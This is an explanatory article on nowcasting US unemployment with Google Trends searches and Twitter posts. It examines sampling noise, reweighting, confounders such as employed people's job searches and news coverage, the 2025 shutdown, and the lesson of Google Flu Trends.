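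The Chicago Fed system's first forecast, which Schneider reported for Reuters, put the September 2025 unemployment rate at 4.3 per cent, unchanged from August. The second, on 2 October, was the same. By then, within days of the system's launch, the federal government had shut down, and the official report due on 3 October did not appear. As Reuters noted, the bank had designed its estimate as an early indication of the official rate and not as a substitute for it, but the estimate had to serve as a substitute for nearly seven weeks.

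The official figure, published on 20 November, was 4.4 per cent. The forecast missed it by 0.1 point, less than the survey's margin of error. A forecast of no change from August would have been equally close.

Nobody can score a nowcast for October, because that month has no official unemployment rate. Erika McEntarfer, whom President Trump had dismissed as head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics that summer, explained in a post quoted by Fortune (2025) that the bureau could still collect October payroll data from firms but could not carry out the household survey, which produces that rate, afterwards.

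The shutdown also cut off data the nowcast needs. The Labor Department's last weekly claims release before the interruption came out on 25 September and covered the week ending 20 September, according to the Association of Public Data Users. Two of the Chicago model's four most important inputs normally come from the weekly release. Google search data was still available, but the tests on past data suggest it is a poor replacement for claims.

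The missing October survey also made it harder to forecast November, because the model predicts the change from one survey week to the next. Without an October rate to start from, a November forecast had to cover two months of change.

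## Sampling and data problems

Google search data remained available during the 2025 shutdown, but a search index is less stable than an official statistic. Google calculates the index from a changing sample of searches, so the same request can return different numbers on different days. Researchers who use Twitter know which messages they collected but have to guess who wrote them, and since 2023 they have had much less access to new messages.

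### Different numbers for the same search

Google stores each Google Trends result for 24 hours and draws a new sample after midnight, Coordinated Universal Time, according to Djorno, Santillana and Yang (2025), in *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing*. Medeiros and Pires (2021), in *The Proper Use of Google Trends in Forecasting Models*, made three downloads of the data on searches for "GDP growth" from January 2009 to January 2019. The correlations between the three series were only 0.50 to 0.56 for Brazil and 0.52 to 0.66 for the United States. One of the Brazilian series peaked on a different date from the other two.

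Cebrián and Domenech (2023), in *Is Google Trends a quality data source?*, found smaller differences for the names of four Austrian cities. They repeated the same requests on six dates in February and March 2021, and the later downloads correlated with the first at 0.79 to 0.94. When they used each download to forecast tourist arrivals, the download date alone could change the forecasts for Graz and Salzburg by more than 5 per cent of average monthly arrivals.

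Estimates for rare searches vary more because few of those searches get into the sample. If a sample contains on average m searches for a term, the typical sampling error is about 1/√m of the term's share. Suppose Google samples a million searches from one week. A term that makes up 0.05 per cent of all searches appears about 500 times, with a typical error of 4.5 per cent. A term that makes up 0.001 per cent appears about ten times, with an error of 32 per cent. Google does not disclose the real sample size. *The (mis)use of Google Trends data in the social sciences*, by Hölzl, Keusch and Sajons, reports that Google did not reply when they asked how it draws the samples.

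Neither of these tests used searches about unemployment. National series for "jobs" or "unemployment" probably vary much less between downloads, since Hölzl and colleagues report that downloads tend to agree for popular terms over periods of at least five years. The problem is more serious for specific phrases, small countries and individual American states.

### What the noise does to a model

Sampling noise usually makes searches look less useful than they are. If two downloads of the index have a correlation of 0.55 and their errors are independent, a regression with the index as its only predictor will give a coefficient about 55 per cent as large as a complete count of searches would give. This may be one reason Tuhkuri found a smaller effect of searches in data for the 50 states than in national data.

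When a model selects from many search terms, noise also affects which ones it keeps. Medeiros and Pires tested this with LASSO, a form of penalised regression. They downloaded data for 20 economic search terms 14 times for each country. In each of 1,000 rounds, they built an artificial target from five of the terms plus random noise, then checked whether LASSO could identify those five using other downloads. On average, it selected 51 to 68 per cent of the variables correctly with single downloads and 65 to 76 per cent with averages of seven downloads.

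The simulation probably overstates the benefit of averaging. In the rounds with single downloads, the target also came from a single download, so both sides of the regression contained sampling noise. Real unemployment does not depend on which searches Google samples. Still, the list of terms a study's model selected might have been different if the researchers had downloaded the data a day later.

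Medeiros and Pires also nowcast daily cases of severe respiratory illness in Brazil in 2020, using only searches related to the pandemic, which were very popular at the time. Across eight different downloads of the search data, the RMSE ranged from 901 to 1,341 cases, so the worst download gave an error almost 50 per cent larger than the best.

### Averaging many downloads

As a remedy, Medeiros and Pires recommend downloading the same series on many days and averaging the results. Two separate averages of seven downloads of "GDP growth" had a correlation of 0.92 for Brazil and 0.95 for the United States. In the Brazilian nowcasts, the average of all eight downloads gave an RMSE of 889 cases, lower than any single download's. For deaths, one of the eight single downloads did slightly better than the average.

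A standard formula shows how many downloads a researcher needs. If single downloads have a correlation of r with each other, two averages of k downloads have a correlation of:

k r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) r)

A researcher needs three downloads to reach 0.95 if r is 0.9, but 16 if r is 0.55. Google draws at most one new sample a day for the same request, so 16 downloads take at least 16 days.

Researchers studying past data have time to collect and average many samples, but a nowcaster does not. The Labor Department publishes initial claims five days after the week ends, so a forecaster can collect only a handful of samples that cover the whole week before then. Averaging the historical data in advance helps only partly, because the model learns its coefficients from clean data but has to apply them to a noisy value for the latest week, the one it is estimating.

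Few researchers average several downloads. Hölzl and colleagues reviewed 360 social-science studies from before 2022 and found that only 26 used more than one download. In research on unemployment, Medeiros and Pires credit D'Amuri and Marcucci's 2017 paper and Borup, Rapach and Schütte's work on unemployment claims with recognising the sampling problem and proposing solutions.

### Joined series, rounding and zeros

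Google's rescaling is harmless within one download, because if every value halves, the regression coefficient doubles. It causes problems when researchers have to join several downloads. Google supplies daily values for only about nine months at a time, so ten years of daily data require at least 14 requests. Researchers join the downloads using overlapping dates. If the same days average 40 in one download and 60 in the next, researchers multiply the first download by 1.5. Any sampling error in the overlap then shifts the whole earlier series.

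Google also rounds the index to whole numbers, which has mattered more since the pandemic. Suppose searches for a term peaked in spring 2020 at seven times their ordinary level. In any download that includes the peak, ordinary weeks have a value of about 14, and the smallest visible change is 1 point, or 7 per cent. A gradual rise in job losses could increase searches by less than that.

Google reports 0 for many terms in small areas because too few people search for them. A state's index may stay at 0 through ordinary weeks and become positive only in a crisis, so a model that uses it cannot detect rises or falls in searches during ordinary weeks.

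These gaps have recently become more common. Djorno and colleagues, who study influenza, found 40 per cent more zeros in their data at the start of 2024. For "nasal congestion" in Alaska, the proportion of zeros roughly doubled between downloads made in February and April of that year. Adding raw search data made their forecasts of flu hospital admissions less accurate. After they grouped related terms, smoothed the series and removed long-term trends, search data improved accuracy by 58 per cent nationally and 24 per cent in the states. Grouping helps because several rare terms together can pass Google's threshold. Nobody appears to have run the same tests for unemployment, but the earlier state-level results may now be harder to reproduce.

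### Testing old forecasts with new downloads

Researchers can look up the American unemployment rate as the government first published it in 2008. For search data, most download the whole history once and treat it as what a forecaster would have seen at the time.

Bock (2018), in *Quantifying macroeconomic expectations in stock markets using Google Trends*, tested 34 search series in forecasts of the monthly US unemployment rate from early 2007 to December 2017. Adding the previous month's searches for "laid off" to an AR model with one lag reduced the MSE by 25 per cent, from 0.036 to 0.027, and the RMSE by 13 per cent. Bock mentions that the data vary from day to day but used only one download, made on 5 March 2018. "Laid off" was the best of the 34 series, and some of its lead may come from a lucky sample. Downloading all 34 again on other days would show whether it still performs best.

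A forecaster in 2008 would also have had sampling noise, so using a single download does not necessarily make forecasts look too accurate. But Google also made improvements in 2011 to how it assigns searches to places, and in 2016 and 2022 to how it collects data. Hölzl and colleagues could not establish whether such changes also alter the figures for earlier years. Djorno and colleagues cite a report that search volumes were higher after the change in January 2022. In a model that includes that month, the new method could produce a false rise in estimated job losses.

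Medeiros and Pires suggest recreating old vintages of the index by requesting only the data up to a past date. This reproduces the scale a forecaster would have had but not the sample, so only an index saved at the time is a true vintage. They requested data on American searches for "refined petroleum" from 2004 to January, February and March 2014. The three series should have been almost identical, but their correlations ranged from 0.01 to 0.27. For the more popular "US inflation", the correlations were 0.44 to 0.64, and up to 0.85 in more recent years.

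### What Google's official interface changes

The programming interface that Google announced in July 2025 keeps its scale fixed, so a forecaster can save each week's figure and add the next without downloading the past again. Anyone who does this from now on will build up an archive of vintages, the data as they were available each week.

The interface is much less useful for repeating earlier studies, because it covers only the latest 1,800 days. At the launch that period began in August 2020, and by early December 2026 it began at the end of 2021. It has therefore never included the 2008–2009 recession or spring 2020, when search data improved forecasts most. Google's announcement does not mention sampling, so repeated requests may still return different values.

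Older tools have disappeared, and Google still limits the new one to selected testers. The developers of pytrends, an unofficial download program, archived it in April 2025 (Rijo 2026, *Explaining Google Trends*). Yi and colleagues had used it to collect the data for PRISM. In December 2019, Google closed Correlate, which D'Amuri and Marcucci had used to find their placebo term "dos".

### Whose searches the index counts

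Even a complete count of searches would not represent the labour force. Hölzl and colleagues point out that Google use varies with age and economic status, and that the mix of users keeps changing. Google publishes nothing about who made the searches, so researchers cannot reweight them.

Dilmaghani (2018) found signs of uneven coverage among Americans aged 16 to 24. Job searches predicted the unemployment rate of White Americans notably better than that of Hispanic Americans, and the fit for African Americans was poor. Adding searches for cheap online leisure, which people without work have more time for, significantly improved the forecasts for Hispanic Americans.

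Google does not separate searches by race, so the largest group has the most influence on the index. Minority groups may also have less internet access or use other search terms. But part of the difference in fit between groups may come from the official figures. The household survey reaches far fewer young African Americans than young White Americans, so the unemployment rate for young African Americans has a larger sampling error and any predictor would fit it less well. Comparing searches with another predictor, such as each group's past unemployment, would help separate these explanations.

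### Guessing the age of Twitter users

Researchers can reweight a sample of Twitter users only if they know traits such as the users' age and sex. Lee and colleagues estimated both from profile pictures and other profile details with a neural network, m3inference. In earlier tests, its macro-F1 score was 90.7 per cent for sex but only 52.2 per cent for broad age brackets. Macro-F1 is the average across categories of the F1 score, 2PR ÷ (P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. If precision and recall are equal in each age bracket, a score of 52.2 per cent means that, on average, about half the users placed in a bracket belong there.

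The random ages and sexes that the team gave to users without a profile picture affect a third of the sample. (The 23 million users with a valid picture would be 73 per cent of the sample, not the 67 per cent that the supplement gives.)

Such errors can undo most of the effect of reweighting. In the earlier invented example with 800,000 users under 30 and 200,000 older ones, correct weights raise the index from 0.28 to 0.50 per cent. If the network puts a quarter of each group in the wrong bracket, the "older" group consists mostly of young people, and reweighting raises the index only to 0.34 per cent, about a quarter of the full correction.

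Reweighting nevertheless greatly improved JoblessBERT's forecasts. The team took each user's state from their profile, so the state weights are probably more accurate than the age weights and may have contributed more to the improvement. Reweighting by state alone would test this.

### Why weights cannot correct for silence

Knowing every user's age would not fully correct the index, because people differ in how willing they are to tweet about losing a job. Suppose that workers under 40 and workers aged 40 or over each make up half the labour force, and that in a given week 4 per cent of the younger unemployed and 1 per cent of the older unemployed disclose their unemployment on Twitter. The table shows the reweighted index before and after two waves of layoffs.

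| | Unemployed, under 40 | Unemployed, 40 and over | True rate | Disclosing, under 40 | Disclosing, 40 and over | Reweighted index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 5% | 5% | 5% | 0.20% | 0.05% | 0.125% |
| Layoffs among younger workers | 7% | 5% | 6% | 0.28% | 0.05% | 0.165% |
| Layoffs among older workers | 5% | 7% | 6% | 0.20% | 0.07% | 0.135% |

Both waves raise unemployment by the same amount, but the index rises by 32 per cent in one and 8 per cent in the other. The weights match the size of each group exactly, but they do not correct this difference, because a low disclosure rate among older workers could mean either that few of them are unemployed or that few of those who are unemployed mention it.

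A forecasting model can allow for this if the difference is constant and layoffs always affect the same mix of people, but neither is certain. Lee and colleagues note that well-publicised layoffs at technology companies during their study probably led to more disclosures. A wave of layoffs among older factory workers might produce far fewer tweets per lost job.

Lee and colleagues compared users with and without a usable location and found similar disclosure rates. They conclude that differences in disclosure are unlikely to explain their main results, but they compared users only on whether their location was usable. Researchers could find out who doesn't disclose their employment status by surveying Twitter users about it and linking the answers to their tweets.

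### Access to tweets after 2023

Lee and colleagues collected tweets up to December 2022. Twitter, now X, has since restricted access so much that the researchers doubt anyone could run their method in real time. Small samples are a poor substitute, because the method depends on a very large number of users.

EU law has not clearly restored researchers' access to platform data. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to give qualified researchers data for studying systemic risks in the EU, such as illegal content or threats to elections. Forecasting American benefit claims does not obviously qualify. Lee and colleagues (2025) said only that the Act may help restore access.

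Other researchers can still check part of the work, because the team has published JoblessBERT and the data needed to evaluate its conclusions. They could compare the forecasts with a seasonal baseline or leave out the week of 21 March 2020. Testing on later data matters because the Michigan index stopped following claims within a year of the end of its original data, but a test on tweets posted after 2022 is much harder to arrange. The users of X have also changed since then, so researchers would need to re-estimate the coefficients and probably label new tweets. The same approach could work with posts from Bluesky, TikTok or YouTube, but researchers would first have to collect several years of posts alongside official claims.

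## What a search or a post says about unemployment

Even complete counts of searches and tweets can change for reasons other than unemployment. Searches for jobs also rise when employed people want better ones, and searches about benefits rise when a government changes the rules. News coverage and new online habits affect both. Any of these can change a nowcast while unemployment stays the same.

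### Job searches by people in work

D'Amuri and Marcucci knew that employed people also search for "jobs". They assumed that the unemployed search more in bad times and the employed search more in good times, so the two effects partly cancel out. They argued that the resulting bias should, if anything, make their forecasts less precise.

How much the employed matter depends on how much less they search. Baker and Fradkin (2014), in *The Impact of Unemployment Insurance on Job Search*, a draft, wrote down what Google's index measures when both groups search. In a simplified form, which assumes that both groups use Google equally often overall, it is:

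index = k × (gᵤNᵤ + gₑNₑ) ÷ (Nᵤ + Nₑ)

Nᵤ and Nₑ are the numbers of unemployed and employed people, and gᵤ and gₑ are the average numbers of job searches per person in each group. The factor k rescales the result so that its peak is 100.

They estimated from Texas data for 2006 to 2011 that people on unemployment benefits searched for jobs eight times as much as employed people, and that unemployed people without benefits searched more still. In a national survey where people record how they spend their time, the ratio was about 50. The table applies both ratios to the formula, starting from an unemployment rate of 5 per cent.

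| | Unemployed search 8 times as much | Unemployed search 50 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Share of job searches made by the unemployed | 30% | 72% |
| Rise in the index if unemployment doubles to 10% | 26% | 71% |
| Rise in the index if employed people search 10% more | 7% | 3% |
| Rise in unemployment that would have the same effect | 1.4 points | 0.2 points |

If the lower ratio is right, employed people make most of the searches, and a modest increase in their searching looks like a severe rise in unemployment. The lower ratio is probably closer to the truth. Bransch, Malik and Mihm (2024) note in *The cyclicality of on-the-job search* that the time-use survey seems to miss much of employed people's job searching, which would make the ratio of 50 too high. In another American survey, by Faberman, Mueller and colleagues (2017) in *Job Search Behavior among the Employed and Non-Employed*,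 about 20 per cent of employed people had looked for work in the previous four weeks.

The claim that these searches only reduce precision holds only if their relation to unemployment stays the same. If they always fall by the same amount when unemployment rises, the index moves less, and the regression gives it a larger coefficient. If they vary at random, the regression gives the index less weight. But if a model is fitted while few employers are hiring, and hiring then recovers, employed people start looking for better jobs. The index rises, and the model overestimates unemployment for as long as the change lasts. These models also include last month's unemployment rate, which reduces the error but doesn't remove it.

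The assumption about good and bad times also looks doubtful. Bransch and colleagues used the British labour force survey, which asks employed people whether they are looking for another job. Between 1992 and 2019, the yearly share who said yes ranged from 5.5 to 7.3 per cent and was higher when unemployment was higher. They found a similar pattern in 31 European countries. Most of the increase came from people who wanted a better job, and a smaller part came from people who feared losing theirs.

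Ahn and Shao (2021), in *The Cyclicality of On-the-Job Search Effort*, also found that employed Americans were more likely to look for work when the economy was weak, although they relied on the same time-use survey that seems to undercount such searches. Faberman and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion, but they base it on a theoretical model of a recession. Their survey results cover only 2013 to 2017, when there was no recession.

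If employed people search more when unemployment is high, their searches strengthen the correlation that D'Amuri and Marcucci found. But those searches could mislead a nowcaster in a recovery. In Britain, the share of employed people looking for another job peaked three years after the recession ended, so an index that includes their searches might stay high after unemployment has begun to fall. In the German data described earlier, more job searches went with lower unemployment, so a forecaster has to estimate even the direction of the relation for each country.

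### How benefit rules change searches

During the 2007–2009 recession, the United States extended the maximum duration of unemployment benefits in many states from 26 to 99 weeks. People with more weeks of benefits left may feel less pressure to find work, so an extension could reduce job searches without any change in unemployment.

Baker and Fradkin tested how benefit extensions affect job search by comparing states that extended unemployment benefits at different times. In their 2014 draft, searches for "jobs" fell by about 2.5 per cent in the month of an extension, and the effect then faded. Among benefit recipients in Texas, those with fewer than ten weeks left searched about twice as much as those with more than 30 weeks left. The published version, Baker and Fradkin (2017), covers changes from 2008 to 2014 and reports no evidence of an economically meaningful effect on total job search.

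An effect too small to matter for benefit policy can still matter for a nowcast. With an unemployment rate of 8 per cent and the ratio of eight from the table, a 2.5 per cent fall in the index corresponds to a drop of more than half a point in unemployment. The published result makes it doubtful that the effect was as large as 2.5 per cent.

Other data do not settle the question. *The General Equilibrium Impacts of Unemployment Insurance* finds that a 10 per cent increase in benefit duration reduced job applications on the website CareerBuilder by 1 per cent. If that relation held for an increase from 26 weeks to 99, applications would have fallen by about 13 per cent. The Chicago Fed's *How Do Unemployment Benefits Relate to Job Search Behavior?* (2020) reports results that conflict with the Texas pattern. In its survey data for 2013 to 2019, people receiving benefits searched especially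 hard and those who had used up their benefits searched less. The two groups may differ in other ways, since people who find jobs quickly never use up their benefits.

Searches about benefits respond more directly to a change in who can claim them. In 2020 Congress created Pandemic Unemployment Assistance, which covered self-employed people and others who could not claim regular unemployment insurance. Many of them had probably never filed a claim and needed to look up how. Their searches raised the search index, but the government counted their applications separately from regular initial claims.

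The Chicago Fed's *Another Look at the Correlation Between Google Trends and Initial Unemployment Insurance* (2020) uses this to explain a change in California. In monthly data for the state's metropolitan areas, a 1 per cent increase in searches about unemployment went with a 0.90 per cent increase in claims during the 2007–2009 recession, but only 0.45 per cent from February to May 2020. A doubling of searches therefore implies 87 per cent more claims in the earlier period but only 37 per cent more in the later one, so a forecaster who relied on the 2007–2009 relationship would have predicted far too many claims in 2020.

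Local figures for the new programme were unavailable, so the bank's economists tested their explanation on weekly data for all states from mid-March to late June 2020. Adding the new programme's claims to regular claims raised R-squared from 0.86 to 0.91. For California, the model's average error fell from 0.31 to 0.23 on a logarithmic scale, or from roughly 36 to 26 per cent.

They conclude that the programme explains most of the difference between the two recessions, but their results show only that it accounts for some of the extra searches. In the state data, a 1 per cent increase in searches went with a 1.00 per cent increase in regular claims, or 1.04 per cent when the new programme was included. The state data therefore did not show the weak relation they wanted to explain. The California figure for 2020 is based on only 52 observations, four months in each area, and might have been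 higher with weekly data or a different period.

### Searches and posts prompted by the news

An announcement can change searches before it changes anyone's circumstances. In spring 2021, 23 American states said they would end the federal pandemic benefits early. On the day a state announced this, its share of national clicks on job adverts was nearly 5 per cent higher than in late April, according to Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed. The increase had vanished by the eighth day, well before the benefits ended. Clicks on adverts for doctors and finance workers also rose, although the benefits mattered less to people in these well-paid fields, so some people may have taken the announcement as a sign that jobs were available.

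News coverage and job losses increase together in a recession, so it is harder to tell which one leads people to search. In June 2020 the Chicago Fed tried to separate the two using unemployment claims and searches from 42 metropolitan areas in four states over 12 weeks. The correlation it found between searches and claims came from changes over time. When its economists compared areas in the same state and week, those with more searches did not have more claims.

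Within each area, weeks with 1 per cent more searches had 0.91 per cent more claims. The economists then controlled for everything that affected a whole state in a given week, including news, policy changes and delays in processing claims. The figure fell to 0.37 per cent but remained statistically significant. News and policy may account for part of the original relation, but not necessarily for all of the fall, because the adjustment also removes the effect of statewide layoffs, which a nowcaster wants to detect.

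Hurricanes, which Aaronson and colleagues used in forecasting the 2020 surge, offer a cleaner test because they cause job losses without months of national reporting about unemployment. Most of the additional searches should therefore come from people who want to file a claim. The Chicago Fed's *Initial UI Claims and Google Trends in the Post-Pandemic Era* (2023) compares Florida's claims and searches with the national figures for six months before and after Hurricane Ian, which struck the state in September 2022. A 1 per cent increase in Florida's searches relative to the national figure went with a 1 per cent increase in its relative claims, much as it had after three earlier hurricanes. Searches can thus follow claims closely without recession news, but the comparison does not measure how many searches such news adds in a recession.

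News may influence searches for some terms more than others. The GDELT Project's *Tracking Media And Search Attention To Unemployment* compares American searches for the single word "unemployment" with the official rate from 2004 to August 2019. The correlation is 0.93, but searches mostly changed direction after the rate did. The exception was November 2008, when searches surged first. GDELT, which monitors news media, suggests that by the time people think of the word "unemployment" they already know that the economy is in trouble. This interpretation is based on a chart rather than a statistical test, but it fits the contrast with Tuhkuri's phrases about claiming benefits, which helped to predict the rate.

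A classifier can filter out many of the tweets that news about unemployment prompts. In the supplement to the study by Lee and colleagues, for example, JoblessBERT assigns a score of 0.01 to "crazy how high the unemployment rate is" and 0.0009 to "so sad how many people are losing their jobs". But news can also prompt people who are unemployed to mention it. The classifier would be right to match their tweets, but the index would rise even without new job losses.

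Lee and colleagues reply with the result mentioned earlier, that JoblessBERT's error was only 15 per cent larger in the quarter of weeks with the least attention to unemployment than in the quarter with the most. The errors are almost certainly relative to how much claims varied within each group of weeks, because all the models, including the baseline that missed one week of 2020 by 2.57 million claims, appear more accurate in 2020 than in the two calmer years. That would be impossible if the errors were in numbers of claims. If so, the model follows the smaller movements of quiet weeks nearly as well, relative to their size, as the large ones.

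However, their measure of attention is Google's index of searches for "unemployment", a word that GDELT found to follow the unemployment rate closely. Both people who lose their jobs and people who read about layoffs search for it, so sorting weeks by this index largely sorts them by how bad the labour market was. The result is good evidence that JoblessBERT works outside a crisis, but it can't show how the model performs when coverage rises and job losses don't.

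A count of news stories or television mentions would separate the two better. Researchers could look for weeks with heavy coverage but few layoffs, such as the weeks after a well-publicised closure at one company, and check whether the model predicts too many claims.

### Changing habits and the lesson of Google Flu Trends

The best-known failure of a search-based nowcast is Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, which used searches to estimate how many Americans were visiting doctors with flu-like illness, about two weeks before the official figures. The estimates seemed accurate at first, but *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer et al., 2014) reported that they exceeded the official figure in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 and were more than double it in early 2013. A simple projection from official figures a few weeks old would have been more accurate. Google stopped publishing the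 estimates in 2015.

Lazer and colleagues put part of the blame on Google's changes to its search engine, such as suggesting related searches, which could increase health searches even if no more people were ill. Smith mentions another suggested cause, which is that people search for something because many others are searching for it.

Unemployment models have some protection against such errors. Google Flu Trends used searches alone, while most of the models described earlier also use the latest official figures and re-estimate their coefficients regularly. But re-estimation takes time to help. If a model is estimated on data from the past 48 months and people suddenly change how they search, only a quarter of its data will reflect the new habits a year later.

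Gradual changes can also make a term useless. GDELT found that the share of American searches containing "employment" fell almost in a straight line from 2004, with practically no sign of the 2008 recession. A researcher could easily have chosen the word because it is obviously related to the labour market.

AI assistants could now cause a similar drift, because someone who asks a chatbot how to claim benefits may never type the question into Google. The index tracks benefit searches as a share of all searches, so it changes only if the two fall at different rates. If a fifth of benefit searches and a tenth of all searches disappear, the share falls by 11 per cent, and a model based on it would show the labour market improving.

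The existing tests provide little evidence on whether this has happened to searches for jobs or benefits. The Hurricane Ian data suggest that the pandemic had not changed the relation between searches and claims, but they cover only one state and end in spring 2023, when few people had used chatbots for long. The Chicago Fed's later evaluation of its unemployment model runs to March 2026 but does not measure the contribution of searches separately. Repeating the hurricane test after a more recent storm would test this directly.

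### Why predicting claims is not predicting unemployment

A model can predict initial claims well and still miss a rise in unemployment, because unemployment also depends on how quickly people find work. In the earlier example of the Chicago Fed's formula, 2 per cent of employed people lost or left their jobs each month, 40 per cent of unemployed people found work or stopped looking, and the unemployment rate settled at 4.8 per cent. If the 40 per cent falls to 33 per cent, the unemployment rate eventually rises to 5.7 per cent, even though the 2 per cent is unchanged. This can happen without any rise in initial claims or in searches about how to file one.

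The benefit records leave out unemployed people who are ineligible or do not apply. Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026) lists independent contractors, people who have not worked recently and people who have used up their benefits among the ineligible. Some eligible people don't know they qualify, and others have employers who discourage them from applying. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates that in some years more than half of the unemployed did not apply. McQuillan and Moore point out in *Barriers to Benefits* (2026) that standard economic models nevertheless assume that everyone eligible receives benefits.

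The share of unemployed people who file for benefits changes with the reasons for unemployment, so a regression can't allow for it as easily as it could for a constant share. Many long-serving employees can claim when firms lay them off, whereas graduates who cannot find a first job add to unemployment but not to claims.

Claims can also rise without a rise in unemployment. The Chicago Fed noted in 2023 that fraudulent applications in Massachusetts had inflated the national count, which may explain part of the gap between claims and searches. Baker and Fradkin also found that some benefit recipients in Texas worked part-time throughout, and the household survey would count them as employed under the official definition.

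The people who labelled JoblessBERT's training tweets judged whether the author was unemployed, not whether the author had just lost a job. Someone who tweets "I need a job" every week for six months can enter the index in each of those weeks but may have filed one claim at the start, or none. The index therefore resembles the number of unemployed people more than the number of new claims, although Lee and colleagues tested it only on claims. The distinction hardly mattered in March 2020, because both numbers rose at once. In a slow downturn with little hiring and few layoffs, the index might overpredict claims but follow the unemployment rate well.
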